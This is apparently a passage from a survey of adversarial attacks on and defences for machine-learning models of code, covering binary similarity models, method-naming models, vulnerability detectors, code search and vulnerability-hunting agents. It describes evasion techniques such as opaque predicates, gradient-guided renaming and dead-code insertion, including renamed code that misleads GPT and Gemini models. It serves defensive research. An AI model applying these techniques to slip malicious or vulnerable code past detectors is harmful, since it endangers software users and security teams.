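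If the normaliser can't determine whether a piece of code runs, it has to keep it, and the standard form then contains whatever the attacker put there. Deleting all suspicious branches is risky because real malicious code may run only under rare conditions. Lucas and colleagues also mention evasive predicates, which almost always have the same outcome, for instance 99.9% of the time. Even a perfect analysis could not remove the rare branch as dead code, because it sometimes runs.

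Sauger and colleagues used opaque predicates to disguise one function as another, the target. They added blocks of dead code until the function's control-flow graph matched the target's, then inserted harmless instructions to make the instruction mix similar too. The attack never queries the model. It counted as a success if the model matched the altered function to the target and no longer to the original. Across eight models, this happened 40% of the time on average, compared with 0% for unaltered functions. Changing only the graph was usually not enough.

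HermesSim resisted the attack best, at 25%. It converts machine code into a graph of operations and their dependencies, leaving out details that don't affect what the code does. Zeek also translates the code into a more uniform language before comparing it, but it did worst, at 74%. Extensive preprocessing therefore doesn't guarantee robustness.

HermesSim also had an AUC, the probability that a true match scores higher than a false one, of 1.00 on the obfuscated functions in EXHIB, some of which contained opaque predicates. However, Fan and colleagues had trained it on other programs altered with the same set of obfuscators, so the result is weak evidence of how it would handle unfamiliar obfuscators. Combinations of obfuscations are also a problem for existing models, according to *ORCAS* (2025).

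HermesSim's AUC was only 0.70 on functions that different people had written to solve the same programming-contest problem, compared with 0.86 for SAFE. In one pair, the first program simulated a train stopping at each station, while the second got the same answer by comparing station numbers. HermesSim's graphs for the two looked very different. An attacker willing to rewrite a function from scratch might therefore get past this kind of preprocessing. However, HermesSim had only 2,322 training functions in this test, which may also have lowered its score.

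### Adversarial training on similarity models

There is little evidence on whether adversarial training would help where preprocessing fails. Jia and colleagues added successful adversarial examples to Asm2Vec's training data and retrained the model once. Its accuracy under attack rose from 8.3% to 15.1% on one collection and from 3.4% to 13.8% on the other. It is unclear whether they generated new adversarial examples against the retrained model. If they reused examples made against the old one, even these small gains probably overstate the improvement.

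Asm2Vec may be a poor candidate for the method. It learns from unlabeled code, so adding an altered function to its training data gives it no signal that the function should match the original.

Sauger and colleagues retrained models on functions altered by their attack. The attack then succeeded less often, but still in a non-negligible share of cases. Because the attack does not use the model, it produces the same examples even when the model's parameters change, so the experiment is closer to data augmentation than to adversarial training. Uhm and colleagues left adversarial training to future work.

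## Models of source code: training against sequences of program edits

Models of source code rely heavily on the names that programmers choose for human readers, so an attacker can mislead the models without changing a program's logic. *Semantic Robustness of Models of Source Code* (Ramakrishnan, Henkel and colleagues, 2020) applies the min-max training of Mądry and colleagues to these models, with an attacker who can combine several kinds of edit.

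### The k-adversary

A k-adversary applies k edits to a program, one after another. It takes each edit from a fixed list of semantics-preserving transformations and tries to make the model's loss as large as possible. Let q be a sequence of k edits including their details, such as the new name in a renaming, and let Q^k be the set of all such sequences. Training then solves

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{q\in\mathcal{Q}^k}L(\theta,\,q(x),\,y)\Big]$$

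This formula is the same as the one for images, except that an edited program q(x) replaces x + δ. The number of edits, k, acts as the budget, but it doesn't limit their size. A single renaming can change fifty places in a long function.

The list has eight edits. Three rename a local variable, a parameter or a field. The other five add a statement that never runs, print a message, wrap the function in a block that catches any exception and passes it on, replace `true` or `false` with an equivalent comparison, and unroll one step of a loop. Printing a message changes what the program does, though not what the function returns.

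Ramakrishnan and colleagues prove that finding the worst sequence of edits is PSPACE-hard, which most computer scientists believe makes it harder than the corresponding problem for images. However, their proof relies on extremely long sequences and an artificial edit, so it has little bearing on sequences of five ordinary edits, where the difficulty comes mainly from the number of possible names.

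### Two edits to one function

Suppose a model has to guess the name of this Python function from its body:

```python
def count_even(numbers):
    total = 0
    for n in numbers:
        if n % 2 == 0:
            total += 1
    return total
```

The attacker wants to rename a local variable and print a message. It applies both edits but leaves the new words blank, which gives a program sketch:

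```python
def count_even(numbers):
    print("HOLE_2")
    HOLE_1 = 0
    for n in numbers:
        if n % 2 == 0:
            HOLE_1 += 1
    return HOLE_1
```

With an input vocabulary of 15,000 words, there are about 225 million ways to fill the two blanks. The attacker can't try them all, so it uses the gradient. The model receives each word as a list of 15,000 numbers, with a 1 for that word and zeros elsewhere. The gradient of the loss with respect to this list estimates how much the loss would rise if each word in the vocabulary filled the blank. One forward and one backward pass through the network produce these estimates for both blanks. If a blank occurs in several places, the attacker averages the estimates from those places.

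Here are some invented estimates:

| Word | HOLE_1, in its three places | HOLE_1, average | HOLE_2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| `index` | 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| `sort` | 0.6, 0.1, −0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| `count` | −0.9, −0.5, −0.7 | −0.7 | −1.1 |

The word `index` is best for both blanks, but the blanks must receive different words. If the attacker fills HOLE_1 first, the variable `total` becomes `index` and the function begins with `print("sort")`. A model that had correctly answered `count_even` might now answer `sort_index`. The attacker measures the actual loss on the completed program, repeats this for the other 63 ordered pairs of edit types, and keeps the program with the highest loss.

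As with other program edits, the gradient gives only rough estimates. The attacker compares the true loss of completed sketches, but not of different fillings of the same sketch, so it doesn't detect a poor choice of word. Scores under this attack are therefore best read as upper limits on how well a model would do against the worst edits.

### Shortcuts in training

Running this search for every program in every batch would take far too long. The number of sequences grows as 8^k, and each edit needs a separate program-analysis tool that works on the syntax tree, while the model reads a different format. Ramakrishnan and colleagues made four simplifications:

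- They trained with one edit at a time (k = 1), which leaves at most eight sketches per program.
- They generated all the sketches before training began, so that only the blanks remained to be filled.
- They refilled the blanks once per pass through the training data, or once every two passes for the slower of their two models.
- They chose the edit type that was worst for a whole batch, not for each program.

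The examples could therefore be out of date by a full pass through 150,000 programs, much longer than the roughly 35 updates in the MalConv experiments. The training loss also gave the unaltered programs a weight of 40%, to protect performance on them.

### Scores before and after training

Ramakrishnan and colleagues trained two models to predict a method's name from its body. They used two collections of Java code and two of Python, each cut down to 150,000 methods for training and 20,000 for testing. The models were seq2seq, a recurrent network that reads the words of the program in order, and code2seq, which reads a sample of paths through the program's syntax tree.

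The score is F1, which combines the share of predicted words that are correct with the share of the true name's words that the model predicted. If the true name is `indexOfTarget` and the model predicts `indexOfValue`, both shares are two thirds, so F1 is also two thirds. The table gives F1 on a scale from 0 to 100, averaged over the four collections.

| Model | Training | Unaltered | One edit | Five edits |
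|---|---|---|---|---|
| seq2seq | Ordinary | 33.3 | 19.7 | 12.1 |
| seq2seq | Data augmentation | 33.7 | 23.5 | 18.2 |
| seq2seq | Worst edit type, random words | 39.1 | 30.2 | 25.1 |
| seq2seq | Adversarial | 39.1 | 33.5 | 29.7 |
| code2seq | Ordinary | 39.4 | 22.2 | 15.4 |
| code2seq | Data augmentation | 39.6 | 22.1 | 15.0 |
| code2seq | Worst edit type, random words | 40.0 | 25.2 | 19.9 |
| code2seq | Adversarial | 40.4 | 28.1 | 23.8 |

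Adversarial training clearly worked better than data augmentation, which added one randomly edited copy of each program. Augmentation had no effect on code2seq. The gradient accounts for only part of adversarial training's advantage. For seq2seq, choosing the worst edit type and filling the blanks at random gave about three quarters of the improvement against single-edit attacks. Random edits had barely helped MalConv, but nobody had selected the worst edit type there.

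Training on single edits also protected the models against sequences of five. This agrees with the MalConv result that a small training budget was nearly as good as a large one, and it makes the method practical. But the five-edit test is weaker than it sounds, because the attacker tried only ten random sequences per program out of 32,768 possible ones. When Ramakrishnan and colleagues tried 50 on one adversarially trained model, its score fell from 29.7 to 27.4. They describe this as saturation, and the decline does slow, but 50 sequences are a tiny fraction of the total.

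Code2seq gained much less than seq2seq. Ramakrishnan and colleagues suspect this is because one edit can change many of code2seq's input paths.

Surprisingly, seq2seq also improved on unaltered code, from 33.3 to 39.1. Training with random words brought the same gain, so it can't be due to the gradient attack. The gain also may not be typical. Jia, Srikant and colleagues (2022) applied the same kind of adversarial training to four tasks in *CLAWSAT*, and scores on unaltered code fell every time, by 0.3 to 1.3 points. Robustness did improve again, with the score under attack on Python summaries, for example, rising from 26.2 to 32.2.

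A more serious gap is that the attacker used the same eight edits in training and testing. The only gradient-free search filled the blanks at random, and it was a weaker attack than the gradient search with the same number of edits. The experiments show robustness to longer sequences of the edits used in training, but they don't test other edits or a stronger gradient-free search.

### A name is not a verdict

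None of these scores can be compared with a malware detector's attack success rate. A detector that changes its answer from "malware" to "harmless" is wrong, but a method name that scores zero can still be reasonable. In one example from the paper, code2seq correctly named a Java method `indexOfTarget`. After someone added logging statements, it changed its answer to `search`, which scores zero but describes the method reasonably well.

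An attacker on a naming model can also lower its score with any of thousands of wrong words, whereas an attacker with a piece of malware needs the classifier to label it benign. Naming models should therefore be easier to fool, although each error may matter less.

Variable names are also legitimate evidence in this task. A variable called `target` is a good reason to put "target" in the method's name, and renaming the variable removes information that a human reader would also have used. Some loss of performance under attack is therefore unavoidable. A detector, by contrast, could in principle ignore variable names.

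One of the four tasks in *CLAWSAT* is a yes-or-no decision about whether two pieces of Java code are clones, meaning that they do the same thing. On this task, the attack lowered an ordinary model's F1 only from 67.2 to 64.4, and adversarial training recovered 1.5 points. On Python summaries, the attack lowered the score by 7.2 points and adversarial training recovered 6.0. Large gains on names and summaries are therefore a poor predictor of gains for detectors, at least under this mild attack, which changed one place in each program.

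### Abstaining, and ignoring most of the program

Bielik and Vechev's *Adversarial Robustness for Code* (2020) took a less favourable view of adversarial training. Their models predicted the type, such as number or string, of each expression in JavaScript and TypeScript programs. A prediction counted as robust only if none of up to 1,300 rounds of edits produced a wrong answer. Adversarial training alone raised robustness by 0.2 to 7 percentage points across five network designs, but it stayed below 58% in all of them.

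Bielik and Vechev blame the length of the input. If a model reads hundreds of lines to predict one type, an edit to any of them can change the prediction. They therefore added two things to adversarial training.

The model may abstain when it isn't confident, which is easier than learning to answer correctly in every case. It also learns which parts of a program to ignore. The method represents the program as a graph and uses gradients to estimate which nodes matter for a prediction. It then keeps the smallest set of connections that still links those nodes to the location of the prediction. For example, a call to `parseInt` with two arguments may be enough to predict the type it returns, so renaming a variable elsewhere can't affect the answer. This is similar to the normalisation used for binary code, except that the model learns what to discard instead of following a list of equivalent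 edits.

After training, one model answered about 30% of the cases and was 99.9% accurate on them. Its robustness was also above 99.9%, but abstaining counts as a success in that figure. The model kept the right answer under every tested edit in 90% of the cases it had answered correctly, and edits could make it abstain in the rest. Attackers could exploit this in a malware detector to produce many undecided files, which somebody would have to examine.

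When the system had to answer every case, the best network reached 67.0% robustness, compared with 52.1% after ordinary training and 57.9% after adversarial training alone. Accuracy on unaltered code was 87.7%, one percentage point higher than before. These results are for small networks from 2020, but it still seems true that adversarial training is easier when the model uses less of the program as input.

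### Contrastive training

Another early approach builds robustness into a model before it learns any particular task. Jain, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Contrastive Code Representation Learning*, used compiler tools to rewrite 1.8 million JavaScript methods in different ways. They trained a network to give two versions of the same method similar internal representations, and to keep other methods apart. If v is the representation of one version, v⁺ that of another version and each v⁻ that of an unrelated method, the loss is

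$$-\log\frac{\exp(v\cdot v^{+}/t)}{\exp(v\cdot v^{+}/t)+\sum_{v^{-}}\exp(v\cdot v^{-}/t)}$$

where t is a constant that controls how sharply the loss reacts to differences. Take t = 1 and three unrelated methods, each with a similarity of 0 to v. If the two versions have a similarity of 2, the loss is 0.34. If a renaming has reduced their similarity to 0 as well, the loss is 1.39, so training pushes the two versions back together.

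On clone detection, the resulting network had an AUC of 75.7% on unaltered programs, slightly above the 74.0% of a network trained to fill in missing words. Under the stronger of two attacks, its AUC fell to 58.3%, while the other network's fell to 4.5%. An AUC far below 50% means that the attacker had made real clones look less alike than unrelated programs. Combining both kinds of training gave the highest AUC on unaltered programs, 79.4%, but the AUC fell to 10.1% under attack.

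The compiler chose its rewrites without regard to the model, so this was data augmentation. Jia, Srikant and colleagues added rewrites chosen to fool the network, and found that later training for a specific task mostly erased the benefit. When that later training was ordinary training on Python summaries, the model scored 30.0 under attack if its earlier training had included the adversarial rewrites and 29.0 if it had not. When the later training was adversarial, the scores were 32.7 and 32.4.

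They did much better by attacking the model once per pass through the data instead of in every batch. The score on attacked code rose to 40.7 and the score on unaltered code to 42.1. In that schedule, the model trains on all the ordinary batches and then again on their attacked versions, so some of the gain may come from the additional training.

### Edits that carry over to larger models

Large code models have not made these attacks obsolete. *Vulnerable Code Search* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) targets a search engine that compares a question with pieces of code and returns the most similar ones. The attacker takes an irrelevant piece of code and renames its functions and variables until it resembles the question, leaving the program's structure unchanged.

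Wang and colleagues chose the names using the gradients of CodeT5+, a model with 110 million parameters, then tested the altered code on other models without adapting it. The altered code moved closer to the question in almost 99% of 10,000 Python cases, both for Nomic-embed-code, which has 7 billion parameters, and for Voyage-code-3, a closed commercial model. The average shift was about as large on Nomic-embed-code as on CodeT5+.

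The effect on search results depended on how many pieces of code were altered. The usual measure is the mean reciprocal rank (MRR), which is 100 if the right code always comes first and 50 if it always comes second. In an extreme test, with about 50 of 500 pieces altered to target each question, MRR fell from 83.0 to 6.0 for Nomic-embed-code and from 87.1 to 9.5 for Voyage-code-3. When 20 questions shared one collection of 500 pieces, with one piece altered to target each question, MRR for Nomic-embed-code fell from 81.2 to 66.8, and the right code nearly always stayed in the top five.

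General-purpose language models, which read the candidates directly, were misled too. GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3.1-Pro were asked to find the function matching a detailed description. Changing the names in just two of the wrong candidates reduced their accuracy by 14 to 22 percentage points across five programming languages, from 92–99% to 70–83%. When the attacker ignored ordinary naming conventions, accuracy fell by only 2 to 6 points. Apparently these models are less likely to choose functions with strange names, a defence that the search models lack. More capable models released since then might do better.

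### Has scale alone brought robustness?

The evidence is mixed, but it doesn't support relying on scale for robustness. Wang and colleagues conclude from their search models that scaling up does not naturally make a model more robust. *Reassessing Code Authorship Attribution in the Era of Language Models* (2025) tested models that identify a program's author, and the attacks succeeded less often against those with 125 million parameters than against larger ones with up to 1.3 billion. These models differed in design and training as well as size, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of scale.

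However, a chapter on the ReCode benchmark in *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) reports that larger models can have better worst-case performance when they write code from altered prompts. The chapter adds that these models, which date from around 2022, may still learn to generalise in a non-robust way.

### Adversarial training of recent code models

Most of the recent retraining experiments still use small models. In *Towards Effective Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Code Models*, Duan, Lin and colleagues (2026) retrained CodeBERT, CodeGPT and CodeT5 on examples from one attack and tested them on examples from others. Their own attack, Strike, uses a language model to add dead code, rewrite loops and reorder statements, and then renames variables.

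On clone detection, CodeGPT and CodeT5 retrained on Strike examples correctly classified 89% to 96% of the pairs altered by each of five attacks. Models retrained on either of two renaming attacks averaged only 75% and 78% on Strike's examples. Training on a wider range of edits thus protected against more attacks, as displacement training had for MalConv.

Retraining improved summaries much less. Summaries of unaltered code scored about 20 on a word-overlap metric, but CodeGPT and CodeT5 scored only 9.9 and 12.3 on Strike's examples even after retraining on that attack. These scores were at most 1.6 points higher than after retraining on renamings.

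Duan and colleagues used fixed sets of altered programs in these tests and did not run new attacks against the retrained models. The code-search experiments give some idea of how much that matters. Wang and colleagues retrained CodeT5+ in two ways and measured how much an attack could raise the similarity between a question and irrelevant code, on a scale where identical representations score 100.

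| CodeT5+ trained on | MRR without attack | Attack made for the original model | Attack made for the retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 72.4 | +39.9 | – |
| Altered code only | 34.1 | −22.7 | +7.1 |
| Altered code and ordinary data | 72.3 | +4.0 | +34.7 |

A new attack on the retrained model removes most of the benefit of mixing ordinary data into the training, although this defence looks nearly complete against the old attack and seems not to harm performance on ordinary code. Training on altered code alone did give real resistance, but it made the model too poor at search to be usable. Wang and colleagues don't describe making new examples as the model changed, so this may be a failure of retraining on fixed examples rather than of adversarial training itself.

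For larger models, the usual defence is still to add altered programs to the training data. The survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) calls this the primary defence against disguised malicious code but warns that it may not generalise to new attacks. *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks via Fine-tuning* (2026) found that training on altered inputs helps, often with a slight loss of ordinary performance, but it altered characters, words and sentences rather than making program edits. *Syntax- and Compilation-Preserving Evasion of LLM Vulnerability Detectors* (2026) tested an 8-billion-parameter Llama model against newly optimised attacks after adversarial fine-tuning. The model resisted the kinds of inserted text it had trained on, but renaming variables fooled it more often than before.

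## Vulnerability detectors: gains that vanish when the edit changes

The Llama detector's uneven robustness is a result from only one model. In *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection*, Risse and Böhme (2023) systematically tested whether training on one kind of edit protects a vulnerability detector against others. They also tested whether detectors notice when the fault is repaired, which is the one edit that should change their answer.

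### Training on one edit and testing on another

Risse and Böhme used six code models, five of them from the leaderboard of CodeXGLUE, a set of benchmarks for such models. Each model classifies a short piece of C or C++ code, usually a single function, as vulnerable or not. All six are small by current standards, with at most 222 million parameters.

They altered the code with eleven semantics-preserving transformations. Some rename or reorder a function's parameters, add or remove comments, or insert code that never runs. Others move the function's body into a separate function or add a call to a new one. The eleventh applies one of the other ten at random to each function.

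For each edit, the test has three steps:

1. Train a model on ordinary code, then measure its score on ordinary test code and on test code altered with this edit.
2. Train a new copy of the model on code altered with this edit, and test it on code altered in the same way.
3. Test the new copy on code altered with each of the other ten edits.

Let s(A, B) be the score after training on A and testing on B, and let a subscript on the training set Tr or the test set Te mark the edit applied to it. The average effect of training on the wrong edit is then

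$$\Delta_{\text{different}}=\frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{k}\sum_{j\neq k}\big[s(\mathrm{Tr}_k,\mathrm{Te}_j)-s(\mathrm{Tr},\mathrm{Te})\big]$$

With N = 11 edits, this averages over 110 combinations for each model.

The code came from two datasets. Devign has 26,400 functions from the open-source projects FFmpeg and QEMU, 46% of them labeled "vulnerable", and the table reports accuracy for it. VulDeePecker has 61,600 code samples, and a smaller share are vulnerable, so the table reports F1 instead. Scores are averages over the six models, on a scale from 0 to 100.

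| Training code | Test code | Devign, accuracy | VulDeePecker, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 65.7 | 87.2 |
| Ordinary | Edited | 63.2 | 82.9 |
| Same edit | Edited | 65.0 | 86.4 |
| Different edit | Edited | 62.5 | 81.3 |

Risse and Böhme report that training detectors on the same edit used in testing restored 69.0% of the lost score on Devign and 66.2% on VulDeePecker. After training on a different edit, the loss was larger than after training on ordinary code, by 30.2% on Devign and 77.5% on VulDeePecker.

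### How large are these losses?

The edits lowered the ordinary models' scores by only 2.5 points on Devign and 4.3 on VulDeePecker. Training on the same edit used in testing recovered 1.8 and 3.5 of those points, while training on a different edit lowered scores by a further 0.7 and 1.6. On Devign's 2,700 test functions, 0.7 points is about 19 functions.

The percentages look larger because they appear to be averages of each model's ratio. On VulDeePecker, for example, the drop for the model CoTexT more than tripled, but only from 0.6 points to 2.0. Two other models had dropped by 9.3 and 8.2 points, and training on a different edit helped them slightly. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the gains do not carry over from one edit to another, but weaker evidence that training on a different edit does harm.

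Small losses matter here because the detectors were not very good to begin with. Answering "not vulnerable" every time would score about 54% on Devign, so a loss of 2.5 points removes more than a fifth of the models' lead over that baseline. The average also covers large differences between edits. Adding white space changed less than 1% of answers from right to wrong. An attacker would instead add a call to a new function, which changed between 1.8% and 18.1%, depending on the model.

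The design probably somewhat understates how well robustness would carry over in practice. As Risse and Böhme describe the algorithm, the altered functions replace the originals, so the model trains on no ordinary code. Lucas et al. and Ramakrishnan et al. both kept ordinary programs in the training. When Risse and Böhme trained on a random mixture of edits and tested on one they had left out, accuracy partly recovered. Some of the edits are near-duplicates, such as different ways of adding comments, which may explain part of that recovery.

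A more important limitation is that nobody chose the edits to fool the model. The training was therefore data augmentation, which had also done little for MalConv, even where guided edits of the same kind worked well. The results are not direct evidence about adversarial training against a k-adversary, although results from the Llama detector suggest that adversarial training can have the same weakness.

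### The edit that should change the answer

A developer could repair the `average` function from the opening example with one line:

```c
int average(int total, int count) {
    if (count == 0) return 0;
    return total / count;
}
```

A good detector should change its answer after this edit, even though the edit alters less text than renaming every variable would. Real repairs can be just as small. *LLMxCPG* (Lekssays, Mouhcine and colleagues, 2025) describes a buffer overflow in an 85-line function that developers fixed by changing one `if` condition.

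Risse and Böhme built a dataset called VulnPatchPairs to test whether detectors notice such repairs. For each of the 13,100 functions labelled vulnerable in Devign, they extracted the repaired version from the project's history. The next table gives the six models' average accuracy in percent.

| Trained on | Tested on Devign | Tested on VulnPatchPairs |
|---|---|---|
| Devign | 65.7 | 43.4 |
| VulnPatchPairs | 55.9 | 59.8 |

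A detector that can't distinguish the two versions gives both the same answer, so it is right about one, wrong about the other, and scores 50%. The models trained on Devign averaged less than that, and the best reached only 52.7%. CodeBERT scored 29.4%, so it must have gotten both versions wrong in at least 41% of the pairs. Something in the repaired code evidently made it more likely to predict a vulnerability. Repairs often add checks, which CodeBERT may have learned to associate with vulnerable functions.

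Training on the pairs raised accuracy on them to 59.8%, but those models scored 55.9% on Devign, barely more than a detector that labels everything "not vulnerable".

Part of the failure may arise because many small code models read only the first 512 tokens (words or parts of words) of a function. *Revisiting Pre-trained Language Models for Vulnerability Detection* (Li, Qi and colleagues, 2025) examined 5,480 pairs from another collection, PrimeVul, and found that in 27% of them, both versions gave such a model the same input. If VulnPatchPairs contains similar pairs, training could not have taught these models to tell the two versions apart.

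### Invariance is only half of the task

Let f be the detector, c a piece of vulnerable code, t a harmless edit and p the repair. A good detector needs both of these properties:

$$f(t(c))=f(c)\qquad\text{and}\qquad f(p(c))\neq f(c)$$

Tests with semantics-preserving transformations measure only the left-hand property, invariance. They don't measure the right-hand property, sensitivity to the fault. A detector that flags every function is perfectly invariant, even though it can't tell vulnerable functions from safe ones.

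Adversarial training adds only examples whose correct label is unchanged, so it trains a model to keep its prediction the same when code is edited. The model has to learn which edits change the label from the ordinary training data, and a dataset without repaired versions has few examples that differ only in the fault. A model can therefore become more robust to renaming and dead code while still failing to detect a missing check, so a robustness figure for a vulnerability detector means little unless the detector can also tell vulnerable functions from repaired ones.

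### Labels that the code cannot settle

Risse and Böhme also examined 100 functions that Devign labels as vulnerable. They confirmed 68, found no vulnerability in 23, and could not decide about the other nine within ten minutes each. They expected their comparisons to hold despite the wrong labels, which is reasonable for the cross-edit test because the same wrong labels apply before and after an edit.

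It is less reasonable for the pairs. If neither version has a vulnerability, a perfect detector labels both as not vulnerable and is marked wrong on one of them. With only 68% of the pairs genuine, a perfect detector would score about 84%. This makes the 59.8% look a little better, but it doesn't explain scores below 50%.

In a later, stricter check, Risse, Liu and Böhme (2024, *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*) drew 100 functions labelled vulnerable from each of three popular collections, and two researchers spent more than 150 hours reviewing them. They confirmed that 47 of the Devign functions were vulnerable, along with 39 from BigVul and 65 from DiverseVul. If "vulnerable" labels were correct only as often as in Devign, a perfect detector would score about 74% on the pairs.

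Many of the wrong labels come from how the collections were built. Their creators looked for commits (recorded changes to a project) that fixed a vulnerability, and labeled every function those commits changed as vulnerable. If a fix adds a parameter to one function, for example, the functions that call it must change too, so they are also labeled vulnerable. In Devign, over half of the wrong labels came from commits that the creators had mistaken for security fixes.

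Even among the correctly labelled functions, none of the 151 confirmed vulnerabilities could be recognised from the function alone. For example, the division by zero in `average` is a security problem only if some other part of the program can call it with a `count` of zero, and DiverseVul contains a real case of this kind. Conversely, for 82 of 90 functions labelled secure, Risse and colleagues could invent a plausible surrounding program that would make the function vulnerable.

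Detectors nevertheless score well on these collections. To find out how, Risse and colleagues trained a simple classifier using only how often each word occurs in a function. It reached an F1 of 0.86 on BigVul, where the best published detector had 0.96, and 0.62 on Devign, where the best had 0.68. On DiverseVul it reached only 0.11, compared with 0.48. Reordering statements doesn't change the word counts, so such a classifier would look perfectly robust to that edit, yet it would miss any fault that comes from doing things in the wrong order.

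Risse and colleagues conclude that classifying isolated functions is the wrong problem, although 88% of the 81 papers they surveyed define vulnerability detection this way. Their evidence is strong for the datasets they examined, and it means that many robustness tests measure whether a detector's educated guess stays the same after the code is edited.

### Tests of newer models in 2025

Li and colleagues evaluated 18 language models, using better labels and training only on code older than the test code. They applied four edits to the 23,144 test functions: swapping the two branches of a condition, splitting a compound condition, converting between types of loop, and reversing a comparison (`a < b` becomes `b > a`). This produced 48,182 variants. Splitting conditions lowered performance by 1.3% on average, while swapping branches lowered it by 15.8%. Some of this loss may be an artefact,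 because a function with many conditions produces many variants, so long and difficult functions carry more weight in the altered test set.

One of the models, UniXcoder, lost only 0.1% on average, which Li and colleagues attribute to its contrastive pre-training. But among the six models Risse and Böhme tested, UniXcoder lost the most accuracy on Devign. Inserting a simple comment hurt it especially. Its robustness evidently depends on the edit, which is a good reason not to trust a ranking based on four edits.

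Even changes in layout mattered. PDBERT, the best of the small models, lost about 6.9% when Li and colleagues removed the line breaks from the test code. Replacing all names and strings with neutral placeholders had less effect, lowering balanced accuracy by about one percentage point on average. (Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of vulnerable functions flagged and the share of harmless ones passed.)

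On newly collected, unedited functions, PDBERT had a balanced accuracy of 71.3%. Only 8% of the functions it flagged were vulnerable, because harmless functions far outnumber vulnerable ones. GPT-5 Mini, a general-purpose reasoning model, did worse at detection than most of the fine-tuned models, but Li and colleagues did not include it in the test with edits.

*SoK* (2025), a study of security problems in AI coding tools, compared six large language models with UniXcoder and found little correlation between clean accuracy and robustness.

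Lekssays and colleagues tried preprocessing instead. In their system, one language model writes search queries for suspicious paths through the code, such as a path from an unchecked length to a memory operation. A program-analysis tool then keeps only the statements that affect those paths, which removes 68% to 91% of the code, and a second language model classifies the rest. Like normalisation of binary code, this filtering should remove irrelevant edits before the code reaches the classifier.

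They tested this with four of Risse and Böhme's edits. Removing comments had no effect because the system discards them. Adding dead code lowered F1 on PrimeVul from 0.62 to 0.49, but that test had only 40 vulnerable functions, and the system found 13 of them instead of 18. On a second collection, SVEN, renaming parameters reduced the share of vulnerable functions found from 95% to 70%.

Lekssays and colleagues say they applied the edits to the shortened code. If so, they inserted the dead code after the step that should have removed it, and the system might do better against an attacker who can edit only the original program.

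Telling vulnerable code from its repaired version was still difficult. The system's accuracy was 60.2% on SVEN, which consists of such pairs, compared with 33% to 51% for four older detectors. Its accuracy was 60.0% on 57 vulnerabilities published in 2025, each paired with its repair. The system's 32-billion-parameter models did about as well as Risse and Böhme's much smaller ones had done after training on pairs, though on different data.

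### Agents that read whole projects

By 2026, AI agents could search large amounts of real software for vulnerabilities. An agent reads a whole project, follows calls between files, and can support its report with an input that crashes the program. Risse and colleagues proposed this kind of proof in 2024 as an alternative to classifying functions.

Much of the criticism of function-level detectors does not apply to an agent that can see the surrounding code and run the program, because it has the missing context and can test for a vulnerability instead of relying on an unreliable label. CyberGym, a benchmark with 1,507 known vulnerabilities from open-source projects, counts an input as a success only if it crashes the vulnerable version and not the repaired one, so every success passes a version of the VulnPatchPairs test. But harmless edits may still make the agent miss a vulnerability,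 since a crash can only confirm one the agent has found.

Ordinary code edits can make an agent miss a vulnerability, at least when the agent isn't allowed to run the program. In *Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis*, Zhu, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) started from the observation that agents found a vulnerability in one version of a project and missed it in the next. In the networking library Mongoose, for example, a developer had moved a few lines into a helper function. The vulnerability was still there, but the agent followed a false lead until its budget ran out.

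Zhu and colleagues collected 21 kinds of edit that developers often make, such as moving repeated code into a shared function or checking a value before using it, and used a language model to apply them to CyberGym projects. To check that the edited projects still worked, they ran the projects' own tests, compared outputs on inputs from 48 hours of automated testing, and confirmed that a known input still caused the crash.

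The developers' edits lowered the average success rate from 32.8% to 19.1% across nine combinations of a model and the software that runs it as an agent. Six synthetic edits of the kind used in older robustness tests, such as inserting dead code, lowered it only to 26.9%. Claude Mythos 5.2 had one of the highest success rates on the original projects but kept only 45% of it after the developers' edits, the smallest share of the nine.

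The instructions forbade the agents to build or run the projects, whereas CyberGym's own instructions tell them to test their input. Of the failed GPT-5.6 Sol runs examined more closely, 80% ended with an input that triggered nothing. An agent that could run the program would have noticed this and could have tried again, so the loss in normal use is probably smaller. Even with four times the money to spend, GPT-5.6 Sol did about 20 points worse on edited projects than on the originals.

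The test was also small. Most of the success rates are multiples of one thirtieth, which suggests ten projects with three attempts each. Zhu and colleagues report that the drop is statistically significant, but they treat the nine agents as the sample and do not account for the choice of projects. They also selected projects that GPT-5.6 Sol could solve in their original form, which favours the originals. However, GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate fell similarly on eight randomly chosen projects, from 66.7% to 36.6%.

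Confusion may not be the only reason the edits lowered the agents' success. Adding a check before a memory operation might block some inputs that would have caused the crash, even if the known input still triggers it. Edits in the reverse direction, such as moving a helper function's code back to where it was used, also lowered success. This would make sense if the agents partly remembered the original projects, whose vulnerabilities are public.

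Normalisation has a similar limit. Zhu and colleagues also had GPT-5.6 Sol rewrite the edited projects before searching them, and told it which edit they had used. This recovered 25.9 points on synthetic edits but only 3.5 on the developers' edits.

Agents that can use tools seem less affected by simple edits. *Capture the Flags* (Honarvar, Coppock and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 agent configurations on altered versions of Python hacking exercises. Renaming and inserted code did little harm, but combined edits and heavier obfuscation did more. In Zhu and colleagues' test, by contrast, renaming cut GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate from 63.3% to 30.0%. Tool use may explain the difference, but so may the programs, since Zhu and colleagues used C and C++ projects.

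*A Systematic Study of Code Obfuscation Against LLM-based Vulnerability Detection* (2025) found that some obfuscations improved detection, apparently by removing misleading clues. Coding agents detected more vulnerabilities than general-purpose language models did, but obfuscation still improved some of their results and worsened others.

The agent program that runs the model also affects the results. On the original projects, GPT-6 Sol succeeded 53.3% of the time with one agent program, 30.0% with another and 20.0% with a third. *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that repair faults rather than find them, and the ranking of models by robustness differed between the two agent programs it used. A robustness result for a model may therefore not apply to a product built on it.

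These experiments tested agents without retraining them on edited projects. Risse and Böhme asked whether such retraining would protect the small detectors against edits they had not seen, and the answer for agents is still unknown.

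## Android malware detectors: must the training examples be real programs?

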